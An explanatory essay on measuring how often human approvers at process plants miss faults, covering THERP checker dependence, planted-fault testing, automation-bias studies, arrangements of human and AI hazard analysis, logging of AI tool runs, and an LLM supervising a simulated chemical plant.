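Many engineers start from figures that Swain and Guttmann drew up for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). Their method is called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

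| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine, with a written list or procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine, without one | 0.20 |
| Special one-off check, such as watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| Second check of the same routine work | 0.5 |

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production. They also assumed that the checker could see the error directly, as with a valve in the wrong position. An approver who has to judge whether a compensating measure is adequate must interpret the evidence, so 0.10 is probably optimistic for that task.

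The figures apply only to checks that take place. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the meter while an assembler tightened it, which would in theory catch nine errors in ten. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be, and the assembler watched the inspector's face rather than the meter until the inspector said it was fine. Swain and Guttmann counted this as one person working without a check.

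### Why two signatures are seldom two checks

If two people each miss one fault in ten, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both will miss only one in a hundred. That is correct only if the first person's miss makes the second person's no more likely. THERP calls the link between them dependence and divides it into five levels. Suppose the second checker, working alone, misses a fault with probability *N*. The chance that this person also misses a fault that the first checker has missed is then:

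| Dependence | Chance that the second checker also misses | With *N* = 0.1 | Faults that both miss, if the first misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 10.0% |

At high dependence, the second checker catches fewer than half of the faults that the first missed. A more skilled second checker would hardly help. If *N* fell from 0.1 to 0.01, 5.05% of faults would still get past both checkers, because most of the second checker's misses come from whatever the two have in common. Reducing the dependence from high to low, with no gain in skill, would cut the figure to 1.5%.

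According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence between two people grows when they work close together in time and place and have similar status, training and responsibilities. A checker who thinks a colleague is reliable may overlook even a clearly visible error. They give the example of one person checking a tax return. Adding a column of figures again in the same direction tends to repeat the mistake, so it is better to add it in the opposite direction, and better still to start afresh the next day. But the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way every time. Similarly, at the solvent tank, a second signer who opens the wiring drawing has a much better chance of noticing that the alarm and the gauge share a sensor than one who reads only the bypass form that the first signer read.

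Two checkers can also miss the same fault without influencing each other, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose each person misses 5% of the easy faults and 55% of the hard ones, and one fault in ten is hard. Each then misses 10% of faults overall. Together they both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.3% of faults, more than three times the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. This may have happened with Geismar's six departments, since it is hard to recognise that a valve removes a vessel's pressure relief when the checklist doesn't ask about it.

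The formulas look more precise than they are. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the values behind them had no documented basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They rewrote all five formulas as *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*, where *a*, the degree of dependence, is 0, 5%, about 14%, 50% or 100%. They then estimated *a* from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%.

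These preliminary results suggest that dependence can be stronger than THERP's middle levels, but they are weak evidence about signatures. Each estimate relies on one or two of 12 to 16 trials in which both actions failed. All eight examples include at least one such trial, and pairs that never failed together would have given lower values. The same student performed both actions in succession, so nobody was checking anyone else's work.

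Swain and Guttmann describe an older experiment in electronics assembly that measured repeated checking. The first inspection found 45% of the defects. If the second had been equally good and independent, it would have found 45% of the remainder, or about 25% of the total, but it found about 15%. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected checkers at a real plant to do worse. They advise giving no credit for more than two checkers of a routine task, which is a good reason to question a form with five signatures.

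Some managers worry that a second signature makes the first person careless. By Swain and Guttmann's formula, at high dependence, the benefit of the second check disappears if the first person's miss rate rises from 10% to 18%, since 0.18 × 0.55 is again about 0.10. Such a rise could easily happen on a busy shift. Swain and Guttmann thought the loss would rarely, if ever, outweigh the benefit, and knew of no case where it had, but their formula implies a smaller margin than that suggests.

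### What experiments show about people checking AI

An approver who reads an AI tool's assessment is in a similar position to a second checker. THERP's formulas describe people, so applying them to software is only an analogy, but the risk is much the same. An approver who reads only the tool's summary will miss any hazard it omits.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) as evidence on this problem. In this randomised experiment, 2,784 participants reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged, instead of only flagging them, put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitude to AI predicted performance better than anything else the team measured, and sceptical participants found errors more reliably. Attitude was not randomised,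 though, so making an approver more sceptical might not help them find more errors.

Annotation has little in common with approving a bypass, so the experiment's error rates shouldn't be applied to a plant. The effect of extra work is more likely to carry over. A supervisor who can accept a permit with one click, but has to rewrite it after refusing, has the same reason to accept as the annotators had.

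Plant approvers are also specialists, who may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) tried to explain why nine studies found this bias and four did not. Much of the evidence for it came from paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when people with relevant expertise did a realistic version of their own work.

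This is encouraging for a supervisor who knows the solvent tank, but Ziadeh and Knoche fitted the explanation to a small number of studies afterwards, and their counts are inconsistent (they describe ten studies with automation bias, not nine). They suggest that the online workers had little incentive to review the AI's advice properly. An approver has a stronger incentive in principle, but someone with 20 permits to issue before work can start also has a reason to hurry. Expertise is also specific, so an instrument engineer who approves a change to a relief system may be closer to the online worker than to the specialist.

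Measuring only accuracy can miss how an AI tool affects a person's judgement. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the UK to decide whether a proposed theme linked some of the words in each set of 16. The AI help was right 70% of the time. Some participants received a recommendation, with or without further help. Others received only tools for exploring the evidence ("hypothesis-driven support"), and a control group had no AI.

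Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than the control group did, and the estimated difference was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group, whose evidence threshold did not differ significantly from the control group's, was the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

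A lower threshold matters at a plant because the two kinds of error have different consequences. Suppose two approvers each make ten mistakes in 100 requests. The first wrongly refuses eight sound requests and approves two dangerous ones, while the second refuses two sound requests and approves eight dangerous ones. They are equally accurate, but the second has approved four times as many dangerous jobs.

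Benk and Miller's result is better evidence for the general concern than for what an approver would do. Participants had to say whether something was present. If the form asks "Is this safe?", a lower threshold for saying yes leads to more wrong approvals, but if it asks "Is there a fault?", the same shift could lead to more refusals. The paper also reports that experts were just as susceptible, but these were members of the public who knew more about the task, not professionals.

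*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control Rooms* (Abbas et al., 2025) describes an experiment in a setting closer to a process plant. In a simulated control room, 47 participants dealt with plant upsets and the resulting alarms. The team collected eye-tracking and smartwatch data, process logs and questionnaires. The paper reports that AI support reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation in the scenarios it tested. The setting transfers well, but participants controlled disturbances as they happened, whereas an approver judges somebody else's request. Lower perceived workload also doesn't show that a person would notice wrong advice.

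Most experiments are too short to show what happens once a tool becomes routine. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They distinguish a habituation effect, which is the difference between people who have had the tool all along and people using it for the first time, from a skilling effect, which is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. Plant approvers could experience both, the second if the server fails. A site can roughly estimate both effects by testing its approvers before the tool arrives, in the first month, a year later, and occasionally with the tool switched off.

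### Planting faults without creating danger

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to give approvers requests with known faults and count how many they approve. The site's own near misses are a good source of faults. At the solvent tank, one planted bypass request might name an operator watching the gauge as the compensating measure, although the gauge has a history of sticking. A planted permit might carry the tag number of the neighbouring tank's switch. To measure automation bias, the site can put similar faults into drafts from its AI tool and drafts by people, then compare the miss rates.

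Before an approver receives a request with a planted fault, someone competent should confirm that the approver could find the fault with the information and time available, and that the rest of the request is sound. The approver's reason for refusing also matters, because someone who refuses a third of requests at random will stop about a third of the planted faults without finding any of them.

Test faults should be placed only in the request. Nobody should move a real tag, loosen a lock, falsify a gas reading or alter a drawing that other people might use. The safest method is to replay old requests in a training copy of the permit system, but approvers will then know they are being tested and read more carefully. Drug factories should probably use only this method, because a false entry in a live batch record could breach the rules on records.

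A test in the live queue is more realistic but needs at least two barriers to stop a signed request from affecting the plant. The planted request should describe a job with no crew assigned and carry a number that the software cannot release. A coordinator who knows about every planted request should be on site and should withdraw any that are still open when they leave. The coordinator should explain the test as soon as the approver decides, because an approver who believes that a trip has failed may stop a transfer or warn the next shift. The site should not plant requests during a start-up, an emergency or a handover, when the distraction would be a hazard.

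To check whether the permit issuer climbed to the tank roof, which a paper test cannot establish, the coordinator can hang a card beside the switch with a word that changes daily and ask issuers to copy the word onto the permit. The card must look nothing like a safety tag. Issuers could still pass the word to each other, but a permit with the previous day's word would be strong evidence that the issuer had not climbed up that day.

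Approvers should know that the programme exists, even if they don't know when the next fault will come. If managers use the results to punish people, approvers will warn each other and the figures will become useless. In the EU, an AI system that scored the results would probably be high-risk under the AI Act.

### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose an approver finds all 29 faults that the site has planted. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of finding 29 in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. This is below 5%, so the site can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 10%. With 28 faults the chance is 5.2%, just too high. In general, for a miss rate of *p* and no misses, the number required is the first whole number above

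ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Planted faults, with no miss | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Few sites could plant 299 faults to test one approver, so a claim that that approver catches 99% of faults will almost always be unproven.

Good approvers can easily fail this test. An approver who misses only 5% of faults has a 23% chance of finding all 29, and one who misses 2% has a 56% chance. After a single miss, the site has not yet shown that the miss rate is below 10%, but it has not shown that the rate is higher either.

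At one planted fault a month, testing one supervisor would take nearly two and a half years. Pooling the results of six supervisors would take five months but hide the differences between them. An average miss rate of 8% could mean that everyone misses about one fault in twelve, or that five people miss none and the sixth misses half.

Comparing AI drafts with human drafts takes more faults than many sites would expect. A site needs about 200 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, using the usual 5% significance test. If the rate rises to 40%, about 32 in each group are enough. A small trial can therefore reveal a serious problem with an AI tool but can't show that there is no problem.

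The calculation also assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones in kind and frequency. A test using 29 wrong tag numbers would measure only how well someone spots wrong tag numbers. Swain and Guttmann associate lower detection with defect rates of 1% or less, so a site that plants a fault in every tenth request will probably make its approvers more alert than usual and measure a miss rate that is too low.

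### Figures the site already has

Planted faults are slow and take effort, while most electronic permit and change systems already record who signed what and when.

| Measure | Useful for finding | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Approvers who never refuse | Well-prepared requests also produce few refusals |
| Amendment rate | Approvers who improve requests instead of refusing them | A corrected spelling counts as much as a corrected isolation |
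| Approvals per hour | Shifts with too many requests to check | Someone may check properly all morning and sign everything at noon |
| Time spent on each request | Checks too short to be real | An open screen may have nobody reading it |
| Changes found necessary later | Faults that got past the approver | Nobody finds a fault without looking for it |

A rejection rate means little without an estimate of how many requests are faulty. Suppose 2% of requests are faulty and an approver catches 90% of the faulty ones. The chance of that approver refusing or correcting none of 200 requests is (1 − 0.018)²⁰⁰, or about 3%, so such a record deserves a closer look. If only 0.2% of requests are faulty, the chance is about 70% and the same record is unremarkable. Setting a target for refusals would make the measure worthless, because approvers would meet it by refusing harmless requests.

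An approver's rate of agreement with an AI tool has the same weakness. If the tool is right 95% of the time and the approver accepts every recommendation, their agreement rate is 100%, but the approver has caught none of the tool's errors.

Signing times are better evidence that a check did not happen than that it did. If a supervisor receives 20 permits at 7:00 and has signed them all by 7:40, each took two minutes on average, too little time to climb to the tank roof and back for every one. A supervisor who took the full 15 minutes for each may have spent that time checking the roof or talking on the phone. Judging approvers by time also underrates experts, who may recognise a bad request in seconds.

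Later corrections come closest of these measures to the real miss rate. They include anything that a pre-startup review, an audit or an incident shows the approver should have caught. But they can arrive very late. Williams approved Geismar's new valves in 2001, and the reboiler burst in 2013, so the approval would have counted as a success for 12 years.

A site can speed this up by having a second engineer review a sample of approved requests without seeing the first approver's comments. Suppose the approver found eight faults in the sample and the engineer finds six, including four of the approver's eight. If the engineer also finds half of all the faults, there were about 8 × 6/4 = 12. The approver therefore missed about four, or a third, and the engineer missed about two of those as well. This estimate assumes that the two reviews are independent. If both people tend to miss the same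 faults, the true number is higher than 12, so the engineer should come from another unit and start from the drawings instead of the form.

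## Arranging AI help so that the approver still judges

A site that measures its approvers' miss rate with and without an AI tool may find that the tool raises it. Changing when approvers see the tool's output is cheaper than replacing the tool, so the site could try that first. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) compares four ways of dividing a hazard analysis between people and an AI tool, and gives a formula for the share of hazards that each way finds. The paper's example is a robot that cares for elderly people, but the formulas would apply equally to a change review at a plant.

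### Four ways to divide the work

In Siddique's worked example, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards (*h* in the formulas below) and the AI finds 65% (*a*).

**Draft and review.** The AI writes the analysis and a person checks it. The model assumes that the reviewer keeps every real hazard the AI found, so the result can't fall below 65%. The review adds only what the person finds among the 35% that the AI missed, and Siddique assumes that four effects limit this:

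- The draft frames the problem, so only 80% of the possible hazards still come readily to mind.
- The reviewer spends 70% of the effort verifying what is on the list, which leaves 30% for what is missing.
- The reviewer drops 30% of their own findings because the AI did not list them.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the time for the analysis to 60%.

Multiplied together, these leave the reviewer with *r* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10, or a tenth of their normal ability to find a missing hazard. The share found is then

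*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* × *h* = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The person and the AI together find 68%, although the person alone would have found 85%. A draft about the wiring, power and explosion protection of the solvent tank's new ultrasonic transmitter would prompt the reviewer to check those three subjects, but not to ask about foam.

**Separate analysis.** People and the AI work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst merges the lists. Most of the remaining misses are hazards that everyone overlooks. Siddique represents these with a correlation *ρ* of 0.3 and a shared blind spot *b* of 0.4. With three people,

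1 − *ρb* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)³(1 − *a*) = 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88

**Clerical help.** People do all the safety reasoning, and the AI formats tables, fills in templates and looks up clauses in standards. The danger is that a clerical task turns into a judgement, as when the AI tidies a list by merging two hazards that only look alike. If this happens with probability *ε* = 0.03 and affects a share *δ* = 0.5 of the hazards, the result is

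*h*(1 − *εδ*) = 0.85 × 0.985 = 0.84

**Person first.** The person completes an analysis, and the AI then looks for gaps in it. The person accepts a share *c* = 0.7 of the AI's valid suggestions. Seeing the person's analysis also narrows the AI's own search by *v* = 0.3. The share found is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *c* × (1 − *v*) × *a* = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

Siddique chose plausible values for all the parameters and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The four percentages are therefore worked examples, and the two-point gap between 88% and 90% is not meaningful. The model also ignores false alarms, so an AI that listed every conceivable hazard would score close to 100%, even though the approver would have to spend hours removing the spurious ones.

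### How good the AI must be before a person only reviews

Siddique also derives the hit rate that the AI needs if draft and review is to find at least as many hazards as the person alone:

*a* ≥ *h*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *rh*)

The paper gives the answer as 0.74, but with its own values the formula gives 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 = 0.84. Putting both numbers back into the formula for draft and review confirms that 0.84 is right. An AI that finds 74% of the hazards leads to a total of 76%, well short of 85%, while one that finds 84% just reaches it. A site that used the printed figure could adopt a tool that made its reviews worse.

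The corrected threshold is almost as high as the person's own hit rate because Siddique assumes that the reviewer keeps only a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. By the same formula, if the AI finds only 65%, the reviewer must keep about two-thirds of that ability.

That tenth is a guess, but changing it a good deal does not alter the conclusion. The most influential assumption is that only 30% of the effort goes into looking for missing hazards, and doubling that share to 60% only raises the result from 68% to 71%. Even a reviewer completely uninfluenced by the draft would find just 83% if managers still cut the time to 60% of the original.

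Time matters just as much in the other arrangements, although the worked figures for them leave it out. If managers cut the person's time by the same 40% in the person-first arrangement, *h* falls to 0.51 and the result drops from 90% to 67%, slightly below draft and review. Asking approvers to think first would therefore have no advantage if their time were cut this much.

The formula for separate analysis has a different problem. With one person instead of three, it gives 84%, which is impossible because the merged list includes everything the person finds alone, and that is already 85%. The formula counts the shared blind spots twice, since the person's 15% of misses should already include them. One person and this AI must find at least 85% between them, and would find 95% if their misses were independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes that optimistic assumption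 when it combines a person who finds 80% with an AI that finds 70% to get 94%. People's misses are seldom independent of each other, so until a site has measured its own overlap, it should expect a result between the minimum and the figure for independent misses.

### When the AI is better than the person

Siddique doubts that current LLMs reach the threshold for most safety analysis. Most of the evidence for this comes from older models, and the HAZOP scores in it don't measure the share of real hazards found. The table shows what happens if a newer tool finds 95% of real hazards and the other values stay the same.

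| Arrangement | AI finds 65% | AI finds 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and review | 68% | 95% |
| Separate analysis, merged | 88%, with three people | At least 95% |
| Clerical help | 84% | 84% |
| Person first | 90% | 92% |

Draft and review does better than person first once the AI finds more than about 91%. Clerical help drops to last because it doesn't use what the AI can find. Siddique's formula would still give 88% for separate analysis, which is again impossible because the merged list includes the 95% that the AI found.

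Person first finds less than the AI alone because the approver rejects three in ten of the AI's good suggestions and because the AI has seen the approver's list. The second cause is easy to remove by having the AI make its own list from the change file without seeing the approver's. With this change (*v* = 0), person first finds 92% with the weaker AI and 95% with the stronger one. A site that doesn't know how good its tool is, as most won't, can therefore use this version without losing much in either case.

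Two medical trials suggest how people work with a stronger AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Clinicians using their usual resources scored 75%. Those working with an AI scored 85% if it gave its opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 90%. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports wider gaps on complex kidney cases, where clinicians scored 37.2% alone and 57.5% with AI, and the AI alone scored 77.1%. Clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, and they lost more accuracy by not adopting its right answers.

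These results count against any procedure that treats the AI's suggestions as distractions for the approver to dismiss. But a written medical case contains most of what the clinician needs, whereas the file on the tank's transmitter does not mention foam. An AI that reads the file better than the approver may therefore still lack information about the tank that the approver has.

### What happens when the person and the AI disagree

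In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared separate judgement with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The ten datasets covered subjects from skin cancer to faked videos, but none were industrial. With ordinary advice, people saw the AI's recommendation before making the final decision. With separate judgement, a person and the AI judged each case independently, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The researchers simulated separate judgement using decisions that people had made without AI.

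Separate judgement was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The advantage came from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, separate judgement was about 12 points less accurate.

An approver should worry about that second figure, since a wrong "no hazard found" can put people in danger. The method also accepts any answer on which the first person and the AI agree, so if both overlooked the foam, no second person would see the case. A plant can therefore use the tie-breaker for disagreements, but it shouldn't treat agreement as a reason to skip the rest of the check.

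Berger and colleagues also measured how people respond when an AI contradicts them, which gives a rough check on two of Siddique's guesses. People who had been right kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, close to the 70% that Siddique assumes. People who had been wrong adopted the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, about half the 70% assumed. Using 34% in the formula lowers the share of hazards that person first finds from 90% to 87%. The true acceptance rate for hazards could be higher than 34%, because it is probably easier to accept a hazard you hadn't thought of than to admit that your diagnosis was wrong.

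### What to record about the tool and the decision

An approver who uses an AI tool depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that uses LLMs for hazard analysis and then analysed that kind of tool with the same method. The method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Many of the hazards it revealed are failures of record-keeping:

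- The software calls the model and does not log it.
- Two documents come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing.
- The model's standing instructions change between runs.
- Someone emails a report while the tool's own checks still show errors.

A tampered description of the plant could also steer the analysis.

Their tool therefore records every run, including the software and model versions, the settings, and a digital fingerprint of the input and the instructions. If its automatic checks find errors, it blocks the PDF and email versions of the report until the errors are gone or an engineer gives a written justification, which is added to the record. The engineer can always read the faulty report to correct it.

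A plant should change this design in two ways. First, it should store the full text of the prompts and answers, because an investigator will want to read what the approver read. By default, the tool stores only fingerprints, which can be used to prove that a text has changed but not to reconstruct it. Second, the plant should use a safer label, such as "no answer", for missing answers. When one model's answers broke off in eight places, the tool recorded those entries as "not applicable". An approver could mistake that for a finding of no hazard, much as the "n/a" answers on Geismar's checklists could be mistaken for a review.

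These controls make a poor analysis easier to trace, but they don't improve it. A report on the transmitter could pass every automatic check and still leave out the foam. Tetteh and colleagues gave the tool 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Adding 21 rules about how to write an analysis raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Eight more rules, on matters such as logging and blocked reports, made no significant difference, which the team expected because single answers don't use those functions.

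Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a recorded acceptance of AI-assisted work shows that an authorised person released it, but does not establish that the work is correct. Tan distinguishes between a person who produces a decision with advice from the AI and a person who accepts a document the AI produced, perhaps after revising it. These roles are easy to confuse on a form. Both require a record of who decided and with what authority, which material came from the AI, what evidence the person consulted, and why they decided as they did. If the site can't provide this record, Tan's rule is to do the work without AI.

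Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote the program for the part's geometry, which passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same values. The procedure therefore did not count the result as a pass and referred the question to an engineer. Similarly, the word "fail-safe" on the transmitter's data sheet should not count as a pass.

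An approver also needs more choices than "approve" and "reject". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a cycle of monitoring the AI, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Their example from air traffic control gives the controller six options:

- accept the recommendation
- override it
- modify it
- ask someone else to verify it
- switch off that function of the AI and work manually
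- escalate the problem

All six make sense for a plant change, which usually allows far more time for a decision than an aircraft in flight does. The framework came out of a seminar of researchers from several disciplines, who filled in its template for four uses of AI. They did not test whether using it helps people catch more errors. They warn that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

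### One approval, from the first question to the log

The three proposals and the person-first arrangement can be combined in one procedure. Suppose the approver must decide whether the ultrasonic transmitter may replace the float switch in the solvent tank's trip.

1. The approver reads the request and the drawing and writes down their own questions. Three or four specific ones are enough, such as what the contact does if the echo disappears. The software saves them with the time and only then shows any AI output.

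2. The tool makes its list from the same file without seeing the approver's questions. It has to cover fixed headings, including power, process conditions, testing and other equipment affected. It gives a source for every point and writes "no answer" where it has none.

3. The approver compares the lists, starting with the points that only the approver raised, because these are the ones a person is most likely to drop. The tool can suggest which entries match, but the approver confirms it.

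4. The approver opens the source for every point on which the decision depends. Suppose the tool reports that the contact opens when the echo is lost, and cites the manual. The page may show that this is one of three settings and that the device leaves the factory with another. The approver also asks the operators about foam.

5. The record shows each disagreement between the approver and the tool. If the source does not settle it, a second engineer decides that point after seeing the question and the evidence, but without being told which answer came from the AI.

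6. The approver chooses one of the six options. For the transmitter this might be "modify": approve the device on condition that the technician sets it to trip on a lost echo and that someone watches it work during a fill with foam present.

7. The approver gives a reason for each AI point they accept as well as for each one they reject. "Agreed" is not a reason. "Manual checked, setting confirmed with the technician" is, and somebody can verify it later.

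8. The approver completes one request before opening the next, and the software has no button for approving several at once.

The seventh step makes accepting a point as much work as rejecting it, unlike in the experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues. Bulk approval would make accepting easier than rejecting again. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, draws on earlier research to warn that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. A list of 20 well-written assessments with one button to approve them all would create both conditions.

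The log should contain the model version, the standing instructions, the documents the tool received, its full answer and the approver's original questions. The questions are especially useful afterwards. If they shrink to "any issues?" over a few months, the approver has gone back to draft and review, even though the software still shows the steps in the right order.

A new model version should go through management of change, like any other software revision. Before approvers use the new version, someone runs it on past requests with known faults and compares its list with the old version's. The comparison should cover individual faults as well as the total, because the new version may find two more faults than the old one but miss the lost-echo setting, and approvers who rely on the tool for such settings need to know. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the test is complete,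 approvers work without the tool in the meantime.

### What this costs in time

The minutes in this table are invented, but a site can replace them with its own after timing a few approvals. They exclude the approver's conversation with the operators, which is needed with or without AI.

| Work on one change | Read the AI's assessment and sign | Own questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Write own questions | 0 minutes | 20 minutes |
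| Read or compare the AI's list | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Open five sources | 0 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Write reasons | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |

At 100 changes a year, the additional 45 minutes per change come to 75 hours, not counting the second engineer's time. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases. If that range applied here, the site would need 22 to 49 second opinions a year, or about 7 to 16 hours at 20 minutes each. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on changes that may stay in the plant for twenty years.

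The full procedure would not be reasonable for every request. For the 1,000 bypass and permit requests in the earlier example, another 45 minutes each would take 750 hours, nearly half of one person's working year, and approvers would soon start skipping steps. The site could keep the full procedure for plant changes, bypasses and the most hazardous permits. For routine permits, it could limit the AI to clerical help so that the issuer can spend the time visiting the job.

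Clerical help could also free some of the time that longer approvals need. Siddique assumes that it saves 30% of the time spent on clerical work. If an engineer spends three hours on the documents for each change, that is 54 minutes, slightly more than the additional time in the table. But the engineer who saves the time may not be the approver who needs it, so a manager may have to move some work between them.

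## Deciding which approvals software may give alone

Software already makes some safety decisions without human approval, as when the solvent tank's trip closes the inlet valve. Many plants also have permissives, conditions that must be met before a machine can start or a valve can open, such as those on Formosa's reactors and Bayer's residue treater.

Engineers accept this because the rule is fixed, they can test it in advance, and it can only stop something or keep it from starting. Once a permissive is satisfied, an operator still decides whether to start. An AI tool that approved a bypass would differ because its decision would remove a protection.

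### What a wrong answer costs

If software wrongly refuses a bypass, the site loses some production while a person looks into it, but if it wrongly approves one, a tank can overfill with nothing to stop it.

EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the electricity industry's research institute, includes a formula for how certain software should be before it acts without a person. If a right decision saves *V* and a wrong one costs *C*, the chance of being right should be at least

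*C* / (*V* + *C*)

In EPRI's example, automating a decision saves $100 and an error costs $2,400, so the threshold is 96%.

Suppose that software approval for the solvent tank saves $100 of the approver's time, and that one wrong approval in 100 causes a fire costing $50 million, an average loss of $500,000 per wrong approval. The software should then be at least 99.98% certain that there is no fault before it approves. It needs much less certainty to refuse. If a needless refusal costs $5,000 in delayed transfers and a justified one avoids an average loss of $500,000, the software should refuse whenever the chance of a fault is above 5,000/505,000, or about 1%.

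These numbers are invented, and money is a poor measure of a death, but the gap would remain wide even if the numbers changed a lot. If the fire cost a tenth as much, the software would still need to be 99.8% certain there was no fault before approving, and it should refuse once the chance of a fault reached 9%.

### When refusing is dangerous

Refusing an approval is safe only if the plant is safe in its current state. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) cites CCPS guidance that process-safety incidents concentrate in start-ups and shutdowns. The accidents at Texas City and Bayer both happened during start-ups. Software that needlessly shuts down a plant therefore exposes it to the risks of an extra restart.

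Refusing a permit to repair the tank's failed trip leaves the tank without a trip. At Formosa, a lock that nobody could override might have blocked an emergency transfer between reactors. Even a simple timer can cause harm if it ends a bypass by switching the trip back on while a technician has a hand in the valve.

Software can have wide authority to refuse work that nobody has started. Where a refusal would stop a running process, delay a safety repair or block an emergency action, somebody has to analyse the consequences before the software gets that authority, as engineers do when they design a trip. In those cases, operators also need a quick way to reach a person who can overrule the refusal.

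### A language model in charge of a simulated plant

Alhazmi, of the chemical company SABIC, tested whether an LLM could keep a simulated plant running through disturbances that its basic controls could not handle. The simulation, the Tennessee Eastman process, is widely used and based on a real chemical process. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor gets too hot, its pressure gets too high, or any of three vessels gets too full or too empty.

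The LLM worked above the basic control loops, and the trips stayed in place. The software consulted it when an alarm sounded and at regular intervals. Each time, it received a summary of the alarms, the trends and the time left before the plant reached each limit. It could try an action on a simulator, which had no information about the actual disturbance. It then chose one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action:

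- change a setpoint (the target value of a control loop) within set limits
- switch on one of two protective functions that engineers had already designed
- run a prepared procedure, such as a 25% production cut
- shut the plant down in an orderly way
- do nothing

The LLM could not move a valve directly. A conventional program, the validator, checked each action against fixed limits. It also simulated setpoint changes and protective functions six hours ahead and rejected any that looked likely to cause a trip.

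Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise, making 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours. In 15 episodes, the basic controls failed to prevent a plant trip. Another 15 needed no action, and in the remaining nine the plant had to switch to a different grade of product. An orderly shutdown counted as a failure.

| Who or what supervised the plant | Episodes within limits, out of 39 | Cost of the model per episode |
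|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 24 | None |
| Basic control with the engineers' protective functions on | 39 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

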